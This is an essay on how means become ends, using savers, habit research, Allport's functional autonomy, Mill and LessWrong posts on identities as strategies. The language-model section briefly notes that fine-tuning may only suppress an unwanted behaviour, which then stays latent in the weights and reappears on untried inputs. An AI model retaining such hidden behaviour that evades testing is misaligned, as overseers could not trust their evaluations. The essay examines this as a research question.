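# When Means Become Ends, and Whether Training or Therapy Can Undo Them

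## How to tell a means from an end

People often come to want something because it gets them something else. A teenager takes up running to lose weight, or a family starts saving money after a bad year. Some of these preferences fade when the reason for them goes. Others last, and the runner still goes out every morning at fifty without thinking about weight. Similarly, rewarding an AI model for a result also strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and that behaviour can continue after the developers change what they reward.

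One view of such preferences holds that a person's identities, tastes and emotional patterns are strategies for deeper values, and that the person can revise them once they recognize those values. This is easier to believe of a preference that still serves some purpose than of one that no longer does, though the two can look identical to an observer.

A *means*, or instrumental preference, is something an agent wants because of what the agent expects it to bring about. An *end*, or terminal preference, is something the agent wants for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first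 case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

Asking someone why she values something might settle whether it is a means or an end for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) works through a chain of such questions. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, but eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so researchers also look at what an agent does when circumstances change.

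### Four people who save

Take four people who each move fifty pounds into a savings account every week. Their bank statements are indistinguishable.

The prudent saver works in a trade with frequent layoffs, has almost no pension and could well be poor in old age. For her, saving is a means, and a sound one. If money in the bank gave her no protection, she would spend it.

The mistaken saver started saving for the same reason, in the same trade. A pension from an old employer will now support him comfortably for life, but he has not opened the letter telling him so and still believes that poverty is near. His saving is an *outdated plan*, a means that an agent still pursues because the agent has not learned that it no longer works or is no longer necessary. His reasoning is valid, but one of its premises is false.

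The Friday saver opens his banking app after lunch and transfers the money while thinking about something else. He had a reason years ago, but his saving is now a *habit*, a response that a cue triggers through past repetition, whether or not the person wants its result now. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), the familiar setting brings the response to mind directly, without calling up the goal that first motivated the learning. A habit can still be useful, as when someone puts on a seatbelt without thinking about safety. People can also override a habit when they have enough motivation and opportunity, so it is not a compulsion.

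A miser likes to see her bank balance rise and has no plans for the money. She may have started saving out of fear, like the miser in the psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), who stayed thrifty after the need for thrift had passed. Even if she did, she now wants the balance for its own sake.

This four-way sorting is a working tool, and psychologists more often use two categories. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, follow a common practice in calling an action goal-directed if it changes both when its result changes in value and when the action stops causing that result. By that test, only the Friday saver has a habit, and the other three are pursuing goals. The finer sorting is useful because those three would respond very differently to an attempt to change them. A real person can also combine several kinds, with a Friday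 routine, a lingering fear of poverty and some fondness for the number on the screen.

### Two tests

The *devaluation test* makes the original result worthless to the agent, then checks whether the behaviour continues. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory version in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Students first learned to press keys for gold and diamonds, both worth money. They then read that gold would cost them money, and the researchers counted how often they still pressed for it.

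For the savers, the original result is protection from poverty. Suppose the government guarantees everyone a comfortable income for life, and all four read the news and believe it. They no longer need savings to protect them. The prudent saver stops saving, and so does the mistaken saver, because the news ends his fear. The Friday saver transfers the money next Friday as usual, and probably for some Fridays after that, until something draws his attention to it. The miser also keeps saving, but deliberately.

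The agent himself has to stop seeing the result as worthwhile. If the mistaken saver never hears of the guarantee, he will go on saving, and an observer who assumes he knows about it will wrongly conclude that he saves out of habit or miserliness.

The *substitute-route test* blocks the usual behaviour and checks whether the agent finds another way to get the same thing. It relies on a difference that Wood and colleagues stress: many interchangeable means can serve one goal, while a habit ties one response to one cue. They borrow the example of a professor who, out of habit, walks up to an entrance he has used for years, although he knows it has closed for renovation. When he gets there, he goes round to an open door because he wants to reach his office.

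Suppose the bank stops offering savings accounts. The prudent saver and the mistaken saver look for some other protection, and the miser looks for somewhere else to build up a balance. The Friday saver taps where the button used to be, gives up and spends the money without feeling any loss. If he went looking for another bank instead, that would suggest he still had some purpose besides the habit, as the professor did.

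Another clue is which substitutes an agent will accept. A prudent saver would accept an insurance policy that covered the same dangers at lower cost, but a miser would refuse it because the premiums would reduce his savings. Similarly, Alice would accept ice cream that was healthier than vegetables if she eats vegetables for her health, but not if she eats them for their taste.

Neither test distinguishes the prudent saver from the mistaken one, because both savers act on a belief that they are at risk of poverty. The tests don't show whether that belief is true, so someone has to check it against the facts.

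| Saver | What keeps the saving going | Devaluation: protection from poverty becomes worthless | Substitute route: the usual account closes | The saver learns the facts about their own finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | Means | Stops | Looks for other protection | Continues, since the danger is real |
| Mistaken | Outdated plan | Stops | Looks for other protection | Stops |
| Friday | Habit | Continues, at least for a while | Does not look | Continues, at least for a while |
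| Miser | End | Continues | Looks for another place to build a balance | Continues |

A habit and a new end both persist after the original goal loses its value, so persistence alone is poor evidence that someone has come to value a thing for itself. Of a habitual saver and a miser, only the miser looks for another way to save when the usual one is blocked.

### What the tests can miss

A means can look like an end, or like a habit, when it serves a second purpose that nobody has noticed. The psychologist Jan De Houwer (2019) gives an example of apparent habit in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*. In a well-known experiment, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema went on eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. De Houwer points out that the regulars, who seem to have eaten from habit, may have wanted something other than good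 taste. If a film feels incomplete to them without popcorn, stale popcorn can still serve that purpose.

The same doubt applies to the miser. She kept saving after she no longer needed the protection from poverty, but saving has many other purposes. The economist John Maynard Keynes listed eight motives for saving, including the enjoyment of independence and "the power to do things", with no definite idea of what to do. He listed pure miserliness separately. But a saver who wanted independence might well keep saving under the government's guarantee, and would certainly look for another bank, as the miser does.

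Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found that models in which people save only to pay for later spending, by themselves or their heirs, could not explain how much the richest households save. Carroll concluded that the simplest model to fit the facts was one in which people either value wealth as an end in itself or get things like power or status from unspent wealth. Both versions have the same practical effect on behaviour, so we can't tell from their saving alone which one is right.

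We can also name the purpose we suspect and test that. If the miser is after status, we can offer her a larger balance that nobody else will ever hear about. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) say in *Kicking the habit* that a valid devaluation test must target the outcome that might actually control the behaviour and be sensitive enough to detect that control. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that much apparent habit in earlier experiments came from devaluation that only partly worked. In those experiments, people ate a snack until they were sick of it, and researchers then checked whether they would still work to earn more. But the participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, and some may have wanted it for later. A saver who doubts that the guarantee will outlast the next election may likewise still want the money. Balleine and Dezfouli note that confusion and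 forgetfulness can also produce what looks like habit.

Wood and colleagues object that this search for other goals need never end. Even after researchers rule out a hundred goals, a critic can suggest one more, so no experiment could refute the claim that all behaviour serves some goal. De Houwer largely agrees, and says that if further studies don't support the rival purpose, researchers should accept that the behaviour is a habit. The same rule seems right for ends. Saying that the miser wants the balance for itself means that she kept saving even without any of the other purposes anyone has thought to test, though the next test could still change that conclusion. Anyone who insists that she must have a deeper purpose should say what it is and what she would do without it.

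### Wanting something for itself and its being good in itself

The miser wants the balance for its own sake, but that does not make it good in itself. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that people often confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The first concerns whether we value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, and the second concerns whether its value comes from itself or from another source. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, illustrates the difference with the miser, who foolishly values money for its own sake although it is valuable only for what it does. A child can also value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake when it has no value at all.

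Writers use these terms loosely. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, for instance, gives "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value. In the saver example, calling something an end only describes what somebody wants. Whether the miser would be better off without that end and whether anyone should try to change her are separate questions.

Two cases from this literature complicate the sorting. Langton describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for itself or for its effects, so the ring is neither an end nor a means to him. A saver who keeps up an account because her grandmother opened it would be a similar case, and none of the four categories fits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes Korsgaard as saying that people value some things, such as luxurious instruments, for their own sakes but on condition that they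 are useful. A person might love a fine fountain pen for itself and lose interest if ink disappeared from the world. Devaluation would end that attachment, so the tests can also mistake something valued for itself for a mere means.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose the Friday saver decides to stop. He moves the banking app off his home screen and sticks a note on his phone, and the transfers stop. This may be *suppression*, where what produces the behaviour remains and can bring it back. Or it may be *removal*, where what produced the behaviour is gone and he would have to learn the routine again. A month without transfers is consistent with both. To tell them apart, someone has to remove the note and put the app back, or wait for a tiring week, and see whether the transfers resume. If a routine that took a year to form returns within two Fridays, it was probably only suppressed.

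Even after long training, an animal soon gives up an action that keeps delivering something it no longer wants. But Balleine and Dezfouli cite studies in which animals persisted with such actions after researchers damaged or inactivated the brain network behind goal-directed control. That is what one would expect if the habit had been there all along but suppressed, though Balleine and Dezfouli favour a theory in which habits and goals mostly cooperate.

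A behaviour's return is evidence of suppression only if the reasons for the behaviour have not returned too. If a new government repeals the guaranteed income and the prudent saver starts saving again, she has not relapsed. She had stopped because saving no longer made sense, not because she was restraining herself, and the repeal gives her a reason to save again. The mistaken saver doesn't need a note on his phone either, once he has read his letter.

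### How a language model is trained

The same questions arise for AI models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, which training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of existing text. Any further training on new examples or rewards is called *fine-tuning*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers supply requests paired with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a *reward function* scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can write the reward function by hand or, as Marklund and colleagues describe, fit it to human judgement.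 To fit it, they record which of two stretches of behaviour a person chooses and adjust the function until it tends to score the chosen one higher.

Both kinds of fine-tuning change a model's weights without labelling any behaviour as a means or an end, so experiments are needed to find out what the trained model will do when a result loses its value or the usual route to it closes. Here, a model's preferences are the pattern of its behaviour in those experiments, whether or not it has feelings. The distinction between suppression and removal also applies to models. After fine-tuning, an unwanted behaviour may be absent from everything the model writes in testing, yet the weights can still produce it in response to an input nobody has tried.

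## The claim that identities, tastes and feelings are strategies

Several members of LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and AI, have argued that people's identities, tastes and feelings are strategies for getting something else. One member, Ruby, argued in 2017 that an identity such as "I am a writer" has a hidden second half: *and therefore* I will have an income, status, friends and lovers. Those are the goals, and being a writer is the plan for reaching them. People rarely spell this out, and Ruby expects that many who pride themselves on their intelligence would need a few moments to say why being intelligent matters to them.

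If Ruby is right, a challenge to an identity hurts because it endangers the goal the identity serves, and it hurts most when the person has no other way to reach that goal. If a publisher rejects two writers, the one who has relied entirely on writing may be devastated, while the one who is also a famous musician with plenty of money and friends is merely disappointed. The remedy would be to find the hidden goal and make it safe. A child who won't accept that he will never be a writer may listen if he also hears that he paints wonderfully. Other people need to notice that they have already reached the goal, or that the plan was never going to work, as when a goth realizes that nobody thinks goths are cool any more.

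In *Keep Your Identity Small*, Graham (2009) had more bluntly advised people to let as little as possible into their identity, because he thought they can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of it. He made a possible exception for "scientist", which commits a person only to following the evidence. Helvellyn, in *Helvellyn's shortform*, prefers an identity with many strands, because a challenge to any one of them is then less threatening. Ruby's musician, who seems to support this view, is protected by success rather than by having many identities. Extra identities help only if they lead to the goal by separate routes. Someone with ten identities that all impress the same friends could lose the benefit of all ten in one quarrel.

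Ruby reports three personal changes. After deciding in 2008 to become an engineer, Ruby grew attached to being a "technical person", but later moved from data science to product management "with little pain" after concluding that the long-term flourishing of civilization mattered more than building cool things. A wish to be wealthy had also kept Ruby from considering non-profit work. That wish disappeared when Ruby recognized that it was about status, and that Ruby was already fairly content with the status Ruby had. The third change was losing a feeling, left over from a religious youth, that the body is shameful and only the mind has dignity. It felt like a core value, but it went away after a few minutes' thought at a workshop, when Ruby considered that none of Ruby's friends saw anything wrong with physical pleasure.

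Ruby's wish for wealth and her shame look like the mistaken saver's thrift, because the wish was for something she had already achieved and the shame guarded against a danger that had passed. Her technical identity is a less clear case, because people often give up one end for a more important one. A miser who empties her account to pay for her daughter's operation may still have wanted money for its own sake.

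### Tastes and feelings

Raemon (2019), in *Propagating Facts into Aesthetics*, makes the more tentative claim that an aesthetic is a mishmash of values, strategies and ways of seeing the world that strengthen one another. A person's values lead her to use certain strategies, the strategies shape what she notices, and what she notices makes the values seem more important. Programmers, for example, learn to find tangled code distasteful because it often contains bugs, and they feel the distaste before finding any particular bug.

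Since such tastes rest partly on beliefs, facts can shift them. Raemon tried this on swamps, which he found ugly partly because of fantasy stories, where they are full of disease and corrupt magic, and partly because of real mosquitoes. He reminded himself that swamps filter water, and that the last wild forest he walked through had brambles that cut him until he bled. Swamps then seemed less ugly to him, though still ugly. He admits that he doesn't know why he finds deserts beautiful, even though they have few resources.

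Raemon's longest example is an argument with his friend Oliver Habryka about cleaning. Raemon loved communities where everyone pitches in, while Habryka thought this wasted people's attention and that it was better to pay for cleaning. After three days Raemon largely agreed, at least for organizations with serious funding. He also became less sure that small favours build the trust that bigger projects need. But he still had a nagging sense that something important and beautiful was being lost.

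Raemon was building on *Naming the Nameless*, a 2018 post in which Sarah Constantin asks where aesthetic preferences come from and whether people still endorse them once they know. Her own example is a brand of kombucha she loves. Its label borrows from hippie culture, but she knows the hippies would have hated the mass production behind it. She concludes that anyone who knows this and still likes the kombucha must also partly dislike it, yet being able to buy it nearby is still one of the reasons she likes her neighbourhood.

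For feelings, the main source is Sotala's *Book summary* (2019) of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. They hold that intense experiences leave people with unconscious predictions, which drive much if not most of their behaviour. One of their patients, Richard, was successful and admired at work but filled with self-doubt whenever he thought of speaking in a meeting. When his therapist asked him to imagine speaking confidently, he found that he expected his colleagues to hate him for it, as people had hated his domineering father. The therapists interpreted his self-doubt as a way of protecting him by keeping him quiet. Sotala connected this with Ruby's idea, since Richard had a strong stake in not being a confident person. Sotala also suspected that the same kind of learning lies behind many tastes.

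### The argument and its first half

Together these posts suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The person acquired the pattern because it promised something she wanted.
2. She keeps it for the same reason.
3. She can find out what the reason is.
4. If she gets the thing another way, or learns that she already has it, the pattern loosens.

In *Book Review* (2019), an essay on therapy books in general, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives grounds for doubting the first premise. He distinguishes "historicism", the idea that a symptom results from something in the patient's past, from "purposefulism", the idea that it serves some purpose related to that past. A man mauled by a dog in childhood may fear dogs for life, and the attack explains his fear without showing that the fear serves a purpose. Alexander also describes a man who kept losing jobs, whose therapist suggested that he was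 failing in order to show his abusive father that the harsh upbringing had not worked. But the man may have been bad at those jobs, or had an attention disorder.

The same doubt applies to Ruby's shame. A child who hears again and again that the body is shameful may believe it as children believe most of what adults tell them, without expecting any approval in return. Raemon, too, may never have expected his love of deserts to get him anything.

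Even when a pattern began as a means, its origin doesn't show why the person keeps it now. It may have outlived its first purpose, as the miser's thrift did. Allport called this functional autonomy. Someone who took up writing to impress people may now write for the income or because he loves it, and we can't determine which from his memories of how he started.

Raemon quotes Alexander's description of how such a change might happen. Alexander believes something unpopular and keeps quiet about it to protect his reputation. Then he starts to look down on people who say it aloud, at first for being bad at public relations and later for being embarrassing. Eventually the belief itself seems ridiculous to him, and he has to force himself to consider the question before he remembers that it is true. He kept quiet as a means of protecting his reputation, but his scorn no longer seems to depend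 on that aim.

### Finding the reason

Richard and Ruby both felt they had found the real reason, but a wrong reason might have felt just as convincing. Alexander sometimes tries to work out a hidden purpose for his patients' symptoms, and says the results always fit "freakishly well". This worries him, because earlier therapists were just as confident when they blamed autism on distant mothers and schizophrenia on overbearing ones, and also reported that their patients improved. Researchers later found that both conditions are largely genetic.

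One safeguard is to come up with several incompatible reasons and see whether they all feel right. Ruby's wish for wealth could also have come from a fear of poverty or a wish to be independent of employers. If those explanations would have seemed just as illuminating, the sense of discovery that came with "status" is weak evidence that status was the real reason.

Ruby's discoveries were also convenient. The technical identity and the wish for wealth interfered with work Ruby had come to consider more important, and the shame spoiled pleasures Ruby was pursuing anyway. Anyone who wants to get rid of a preference has a motive to decide it was only a means. The evidence would be stronger if someone traced an identity they cherished to a goal they had already reached, and then lost interest in that identity against their will.

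The cases in Ecker and colleagues' book suggest that finding the right reason is sometimes enough and sometimes not. In *Mental Mountains* (2019), another essay on the book, Alexander stresses that Richard felt as anxious as ever after he saw the connection with his father. But Sotala's summary includes a woman from the same book whose hidden belief began to seem silly to her as soon as she became conscious of it.

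### Whether the pattern loosens

The posts support the fourth premise mostly with people's reports about themselves. For example, Sotala (2024) writes in *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist* that he once drew hope from being a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will overcome human limits such as ageing. He says he lost interest in the identity after it stopped being "a useful emotional strategy".

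Sotala lists many causes. The technologies were slow to arrive, he could contribute little to them, and trying to do so was bad for him. Thinking about the philosophy of personal identity had reduced his fear of death. Therapy and attention to his everyday circumstances relieved his anxiety better than hoping for AI to solve everything. AI had also come to seem more likely to lead to a dystopia. Only the relief from therapy is clearly another way of reaching the same goal. In the other cases, the plan stopped looking promising or he cared less about the goal. These causes all fit the idea that the identity was a means, but too much changed at once to say which of them made the difference.

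His case also has a simpler explanation. He later told a reader that he uses an identity partly to describe himself, and that "transhumanist" would be inaccurate for someone who no longer did anything to set himself apart as one. Similarly, people stop calling themselves students when they graduate, regardless of how being a student made them feel.

People seldom publish essays about examining an identity for a month and keeping it, so the published cases are probably more successful than average. Alexander describes some of the failures that such essays leave out. Among a few hundred patients, he has seen none make the sudden, extraordinary and lasting change that therapy books describe, although many improved a little and a few turned their lives around over years. When he tells patients what purpose their symptoms might serve, they usually say that it sounds plausible and keep having symptoms.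 This doesn't refute Ecker and colleagues, because he may have suggested the wrong purposes and most of his patients had conventional therapy, but it does suggest that a plausible explanation achieves little by itself.

Raemon's cleaning dispute is harder to interpret. A paid cleaner tidies the room, and he had come to doubt that the small favours did much for trust, yet he still missed the old way. Perhaps he valued mutual help for its own sake. But he also believed that cleaning together gives people a sense of ownership and helps them relate to each other, which a hired cleaner can't do. One test would be whether he still missed the shared sweeping in a community that got those benefits another way, such as by cooking together. If he did, that would count against treating the sweeping as a means.

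### What would count against the claim

As with habits, a defender of the claim can always suggest another hidden goal, so they must name the goal in advance. It would then count against the claim if someone reached the goal, believed she had, and remained as attached to the identity as before, or if she turned down every other route to the goal, however good.

Success might make people more resilient in general, so Ruby's prediction about the two authors needs a closer comparison. If a writer wants above all to earn the respect of his father, who despises popular music, becoming a famous musician should do little to ease his disappointment over a rejected manuscript. If fame helped him as much as it helps other writers, general confidence would explain the effect better than a hidden goal.

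Researchers could also test whether finding the real goal behind an identity is what makes people more flexible. They could help one group look for the goals behind their identities and give another group equally plausible goals drawn from other people's lives. If both groups became equally flexible, finding the real goal would not explain the change.

According to Sotala's summary, Ecker and colleagues attribute some failures to a second emotional pattern that makes the change seem dangerous to the patient, and say the therapist must deal with that pattern first. This may well be true of some patients, but it could also be used to excuse any failure. A therapist who relies on this explanation should say what the second pattern is before trying again.

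### Ruby's inference from feeling threatened

When Ruby began to question the shame about the body, the questioning felt exactly like a social threat. Ruby reasoned that the shame could not be a core value, because questioning a core value would not feel that way. The argument is valid, but this premise is its weak point.

People often share their core values with a group and would lose friends if they gave those values up. A devout woman may love God for his own sake and also know that her family would shun her if she stopped believing. Questioning her faith would feel socially dangerous, but her love of God would still be an end in itself. Someone might even want other people's approval for its own sake.

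The feeling can still be evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it accompanies eight in ten attitudes that people hold for the sake of approval, but only four in ten core values. Someone who first thought the shame was equally likely to be either kind should then put the chance that it depended on approval at two in three. If the feeling were equally common in both groups, it would not help Ruby tell which kind the shame was.

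Ruby then considered the facts and saw that friends would not disapprove, and the shame went away. Ruby was suspicious of the change for some time, but reports enjoying all kinds of pleasure since then without guilt. The mistaken saver would respond the same way to reading his letter. The inference from the threat was unsound, but Ruby's response is better evidence, and it makes an outdated plan the most likely explanation.

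### A more modest version

Supporters differ over how far the claim reaches. *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* (2026) conjectures that problems that resist being solved are "nearly always" part of a solution to some social problem. A more defensible version is that many identities, tastes and feelings are outdated plans, but many others are not. In *locally optimal psychology*, an online discussion, one participant similarly points out that depression can result from a strategy without being one. Coherence therapy, which Ecker and colleagues developed, itself distinguishes three types of depression, only some of which are strategies.

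One plausible reason why outdated plans might be common is that through most of human history children faced frequent physical danger, severe scarcity and rigid social rules (Ngo, 2023, *We learn long-lasting strategies to protect ourselves from danger and rejection*). Someone who learned as a child to avoid every risk of rejection may keep doing so as an adult, when a rejection would do her much less harm.

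But adults have had years to notice that things have changed. In *Mental Mountains*, Alexander answers that what a person learns in one part of life often doesn't carry over to another. People who know that there are no ghosts can still be afraid to spend a night in a supposedly haunted house. This separation is often useful. After a few years in Japan, Alexander went back to American manners without effort, except that he still bowed when someone handed him something. But the separation also means that a person can know her friends are tolerant and still feel shame as if they were not. She has learned the fact but isn't applying it to her shame, which would explain how Ruby could take only a few minutes to lose a feeling she had had for years.

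The modest version also allows for plans that are not outdated. Tómas, another patient in Sotala's summary, believed that nobody in his life really understood him. He said that a therapist, who was paid for empathy, could never be the person he needed. If his belief was true, only a change in his life could help him.

This version fits the reported cases better than the stronger ones do, but "many" is still a guess because nobody in these posts counts how many patterns are outdated plans. Wrongly treating something as a strategy can also do harm. Therapists who traced homosexuality to anger at mothers were treating something that needed no cure. If Raemon had convinced himself that he loved mutual help only as a way to keep rooms tidy, he might have given up something he valued for its own sake.

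### Where the deeper values stop

Ruby traced the wish for wealth only as far as status, but we can also ask what the status was for and, if the answer is approval, what the approval was for. This chain could go on forever, loop back on itself, or end in something the person wants for its own sake. If it ends, not everything a person wants is a strategy. If it loops, as in Raemon's picture of values and strategies that strengthen each other, there may be no deepest value to find.

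The devaluation test gives "deeper" a definite meaning. Status is deeper than wealth for someone who would lose interest in wealth if it brought no status, but would still want status if it brought no wealth. Some pairs of goals will have no such order. A scientist might want recognition partly to do more research, and want to do research partly for the recognition, in which case neither goal is deeper.

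People also tend to stop asking whether a value is a strategy when they reach one they approve of. Ruby gave up the technical identity for civilization's long-term flourishing, but caring about civilization can win approval too, and Ruby did not question that value in the same way. Raemon openly does something similar. He revises his tastes because he prefers consistency and true beliefs, and he says this preference is itself aesthetic and that he takes it at face value. He may have learned to love the truth because it was useful, or because people he admired loved it, but that would not show that he now loves it only as a means.

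## How something wanted as a means comes to be wanted for itself

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, yet he admitted that some people desire money or virtue for its own sake. He therefore had to explain how something like Raemon's love of truth could begin as a means and become an end.

Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it will buy, but they connect it so often with things they enjoy that some come to want it for itself. Their wish to own it can keep growing while their wish to spend it declines. He thought that the love of power and fame grows in much the same way, although power and fame seem to bring some pleasure of their own from the start.

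Mill fitted this into his theory by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill used "happiness" to mean pleasure, and if people want money for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they want.

The dispute is partly about whether the miser wants the money or the pleasure of owning it. If she refused to trade her savings for a drug that gave her the same pleasure, the pleasure couldn't be all she wanted. Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that helping a stranger across the street can give a man a warm feeling only if he cares what happens to her, so the feeling can't be his whole purpose. The miser's pleasure in her balance may likewise depend on her already wanting it to rise.

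Mill also noticed that people keep doing some things from habit after they have stopped desiring them, sometimes without realizing it until afterwards and sometimes against their considered preference. The Friday saver, who never came to love saving, is an example.

### Allport's theory

Allport built a theory of personality around such changes. His opponents traced every adult motive to a few that all people share. The psychologist William McDougall, for example, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care to the same parental instinct. Allport agreed that every adult motive has a history reaching back to infancy, but he denied that the early motive still powers the later one, just as a seed doesn't feed the full-grown tree that came from it.

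To explain how a motive becomes independent, he borrowed a distinction from another psychologist, Robert Woodworth. A *mechanism* is any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment, and a *drive* is the process in the nervous system that sets mechanisms going. A hungry person who has to earn money, go to market and cook before eating needs a long chain of mechanisms, each of which helps to start the next. At first, hunger alone drives the whole chain. With time, some of the mechanisms begin to run without hunger and create desires of their own, so the person might come to enjoy the market even when they need no food.

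McDougall had already asked why, if mechanisms can become drives, the most practised ones don't drive people hardest. Adults have been walking and dressing for decades, but they rarely do either for its own sake. Allport thought the objection required a correction, and concluded that only an unfinished skill supplies its own motive. A learner is eager to master a car, but once driving has become automatic, he drives to get somewhere. Art, science and love can last as motives because nobody ever perfects them. In support, Allport cited experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and went back to them despite considerable opposition.

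### New ends and old habits among his cases

One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who is now a wealthy banker. He may have come to love the sea only because it gave him a living. He no longer needs that living, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than ever. This is unlikely to be a habit, because little in a bank would set off the routines of a ship. If no ship would hire him, he could buy a boat to get back to sea. The sea looks like an end for him, unless he actually misses his youth or his old shipmates. Seeing whether a reunion with them on land eased his longing would help to show whether he misses the sea or the company.

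The reluctant mother is a stronger case. She doesn't want her baby, and she looks after it because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, or hopes for support in old age. As she cares for the child, she comes to love it. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her money, the neighbours criticize her for indulging him, and the law no longer obliges her to help. Nearly all her original reasons for looking after him are gone, as in a devaluation test, but she stands by him. If the prison stopped her visits, she would presumably write to him, and she would not trade him for a better-behaved son.

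Even so, her fear of the neighbours may only have kept her close to the child long enough to grow fond of him for other reasons, rather than turning into love itself. The same doubt applies to Allport's student, who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. The convenient hour may only have exposed him to a subject he then came to enjoy for its own sake. The miser is different, because money has little appeal to anyone who doesn't connect it with what it buys. A means can therefore lead to a new end in at least two ways. It can take on some of the appeal of what it brings, or it can introduce someone to a thing she would have liked anyway.

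Allport also describes a good workman who can't do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. He may be following a practised routine, or he may care about quality for its own sake. One could test this by giving him unfamiliar tools. If he was only following a routine, he might do poor work and not mind, but if he cared about quality, he would learn to use the new tools properly.

Most of the animal evidence points to habit. Rats that had learned a routine while hungry often kept performing it after they were full, which is a rough devaluation test. Other rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after learning a short, easy one to the same goal. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears, which made them try to clean it off, and repeated this four days later. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope,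 but the rats still made many more cleaning movements than untreated rats.

None of these experiments tested whether the rats would look for a substitute if something blocked their usual movements. But scratching an ear that no longer itches is more like the Friday saver's transfers than the miser's hoarding. Allport's correction also counts against using these cases as evidence of new motives. Running a familiar path and scratching an ear are fully learned, automatic skills, and by his account such skills supply no motive of their own.

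He also gave neuroses a prominent place. Phobias, tics and stammers are stubborn, he argued, because they have become independent of whatever caused them, so uncovering the cause changes nothing. His example was the writer William Ellery Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to an early fright from a locomotive and got no relief. But a phobia is not an end, since most people who have one would gladly lose it. Leonard's fear may not have been independent of its original purpose either. Part of him may still have expected the danger, in which case the fear was an outdated means of avoiding it, like the self-doubt of Ecker's patient Richard.

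### Slow extinction

In *A Critique of G. W. Allport's Theory of Motivation* (1940), the philosopher Peter Bertocci doubted that a motive could become entirely independent of the basic needs it grew out of. A defender of that view could say that the banker still longs for the sea because it meets a lasting need, perhaps for adventure or freedom, that the bank doesn't meet. If the need is for adventure, the banker should be just as happy with mountaineering.

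The psychologist David McClelland made a more testable criticism in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942). He proposed that motives that seem independent are undergoing very slow extinction, the decline of a learned response when its cue or action no longer brings the expected result. Animals take especially long to give up a response that was rewarded only occasionally, so an observer who looks too early could mistake a slow decline for independence.

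Olson's rats are no evidence against this, because Allport admitted that he didn't know whether their habit was permanent. The miser would be better evidence. If her thrift were dying out, it should weaken over the years, but Allport and Mill both say that a love of money can grow stronger, though neither gives any measurements. The case of the sailor who became a banker can't settle the matter, because extinction normally requires someone to repeat the behaviour without getting the reward, and the banker hasn't gone back to sea.

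Allport later divided functional autonomy into two kinds. A McGraw Hill textbook outline defines *perseverative* autonomy as the tendency of certain basic behaviours, such as addictive ones, to continue without reinforcement. *Propriate* autonomy belongs to motives related to the *proprium*, Allport's word for the self. *Gordon Allport*, an online introduction to his work, describes the proprium as the parts of a person's experience that she finds most essential, warm and central. The rats' scratching would be perseverative and the mother's love propriate. Allport also held that some motives never become autonomous.

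Accepting this division means conceding a good deal to the critics, since it separates the rats from the cases that matter most for personality. The division resembles the distinction between habits and ends but doesn't match it exactly. Someone can enjoy crosswords for their own sake without thinking they have anything to do with who she is. An addict whose usual supplier disappears will often go to great lengths to find another, which a mere habit would not make him do.

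### What rewards do to interest

On Mill's account, a thing gains appeal from the pleasures people associate with it. If association were the full explanation, paying people to do something should make them like it more. Allport cited an industrial finding that seems to fit, in which workers who sped up for a special bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. But they may have done so out of habit, or because they thought their managers now expected it.

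The psychologist Edward Deci tested the idea more directly in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971). Twenty-four students each spent three sessions on Soma, a puzzle in which players assemble irregular blocks into shapes. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for every shape they completed. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do whatever they liked. While they were earning money, the paid students worked on the puzzle longer during this break. In the third session, when the pay had stopped, they spent about fifty seconds less on it than in the first, while the unpaid students spent slightly more. With so few students, this was only weak evidence that payment had reduced their interest.

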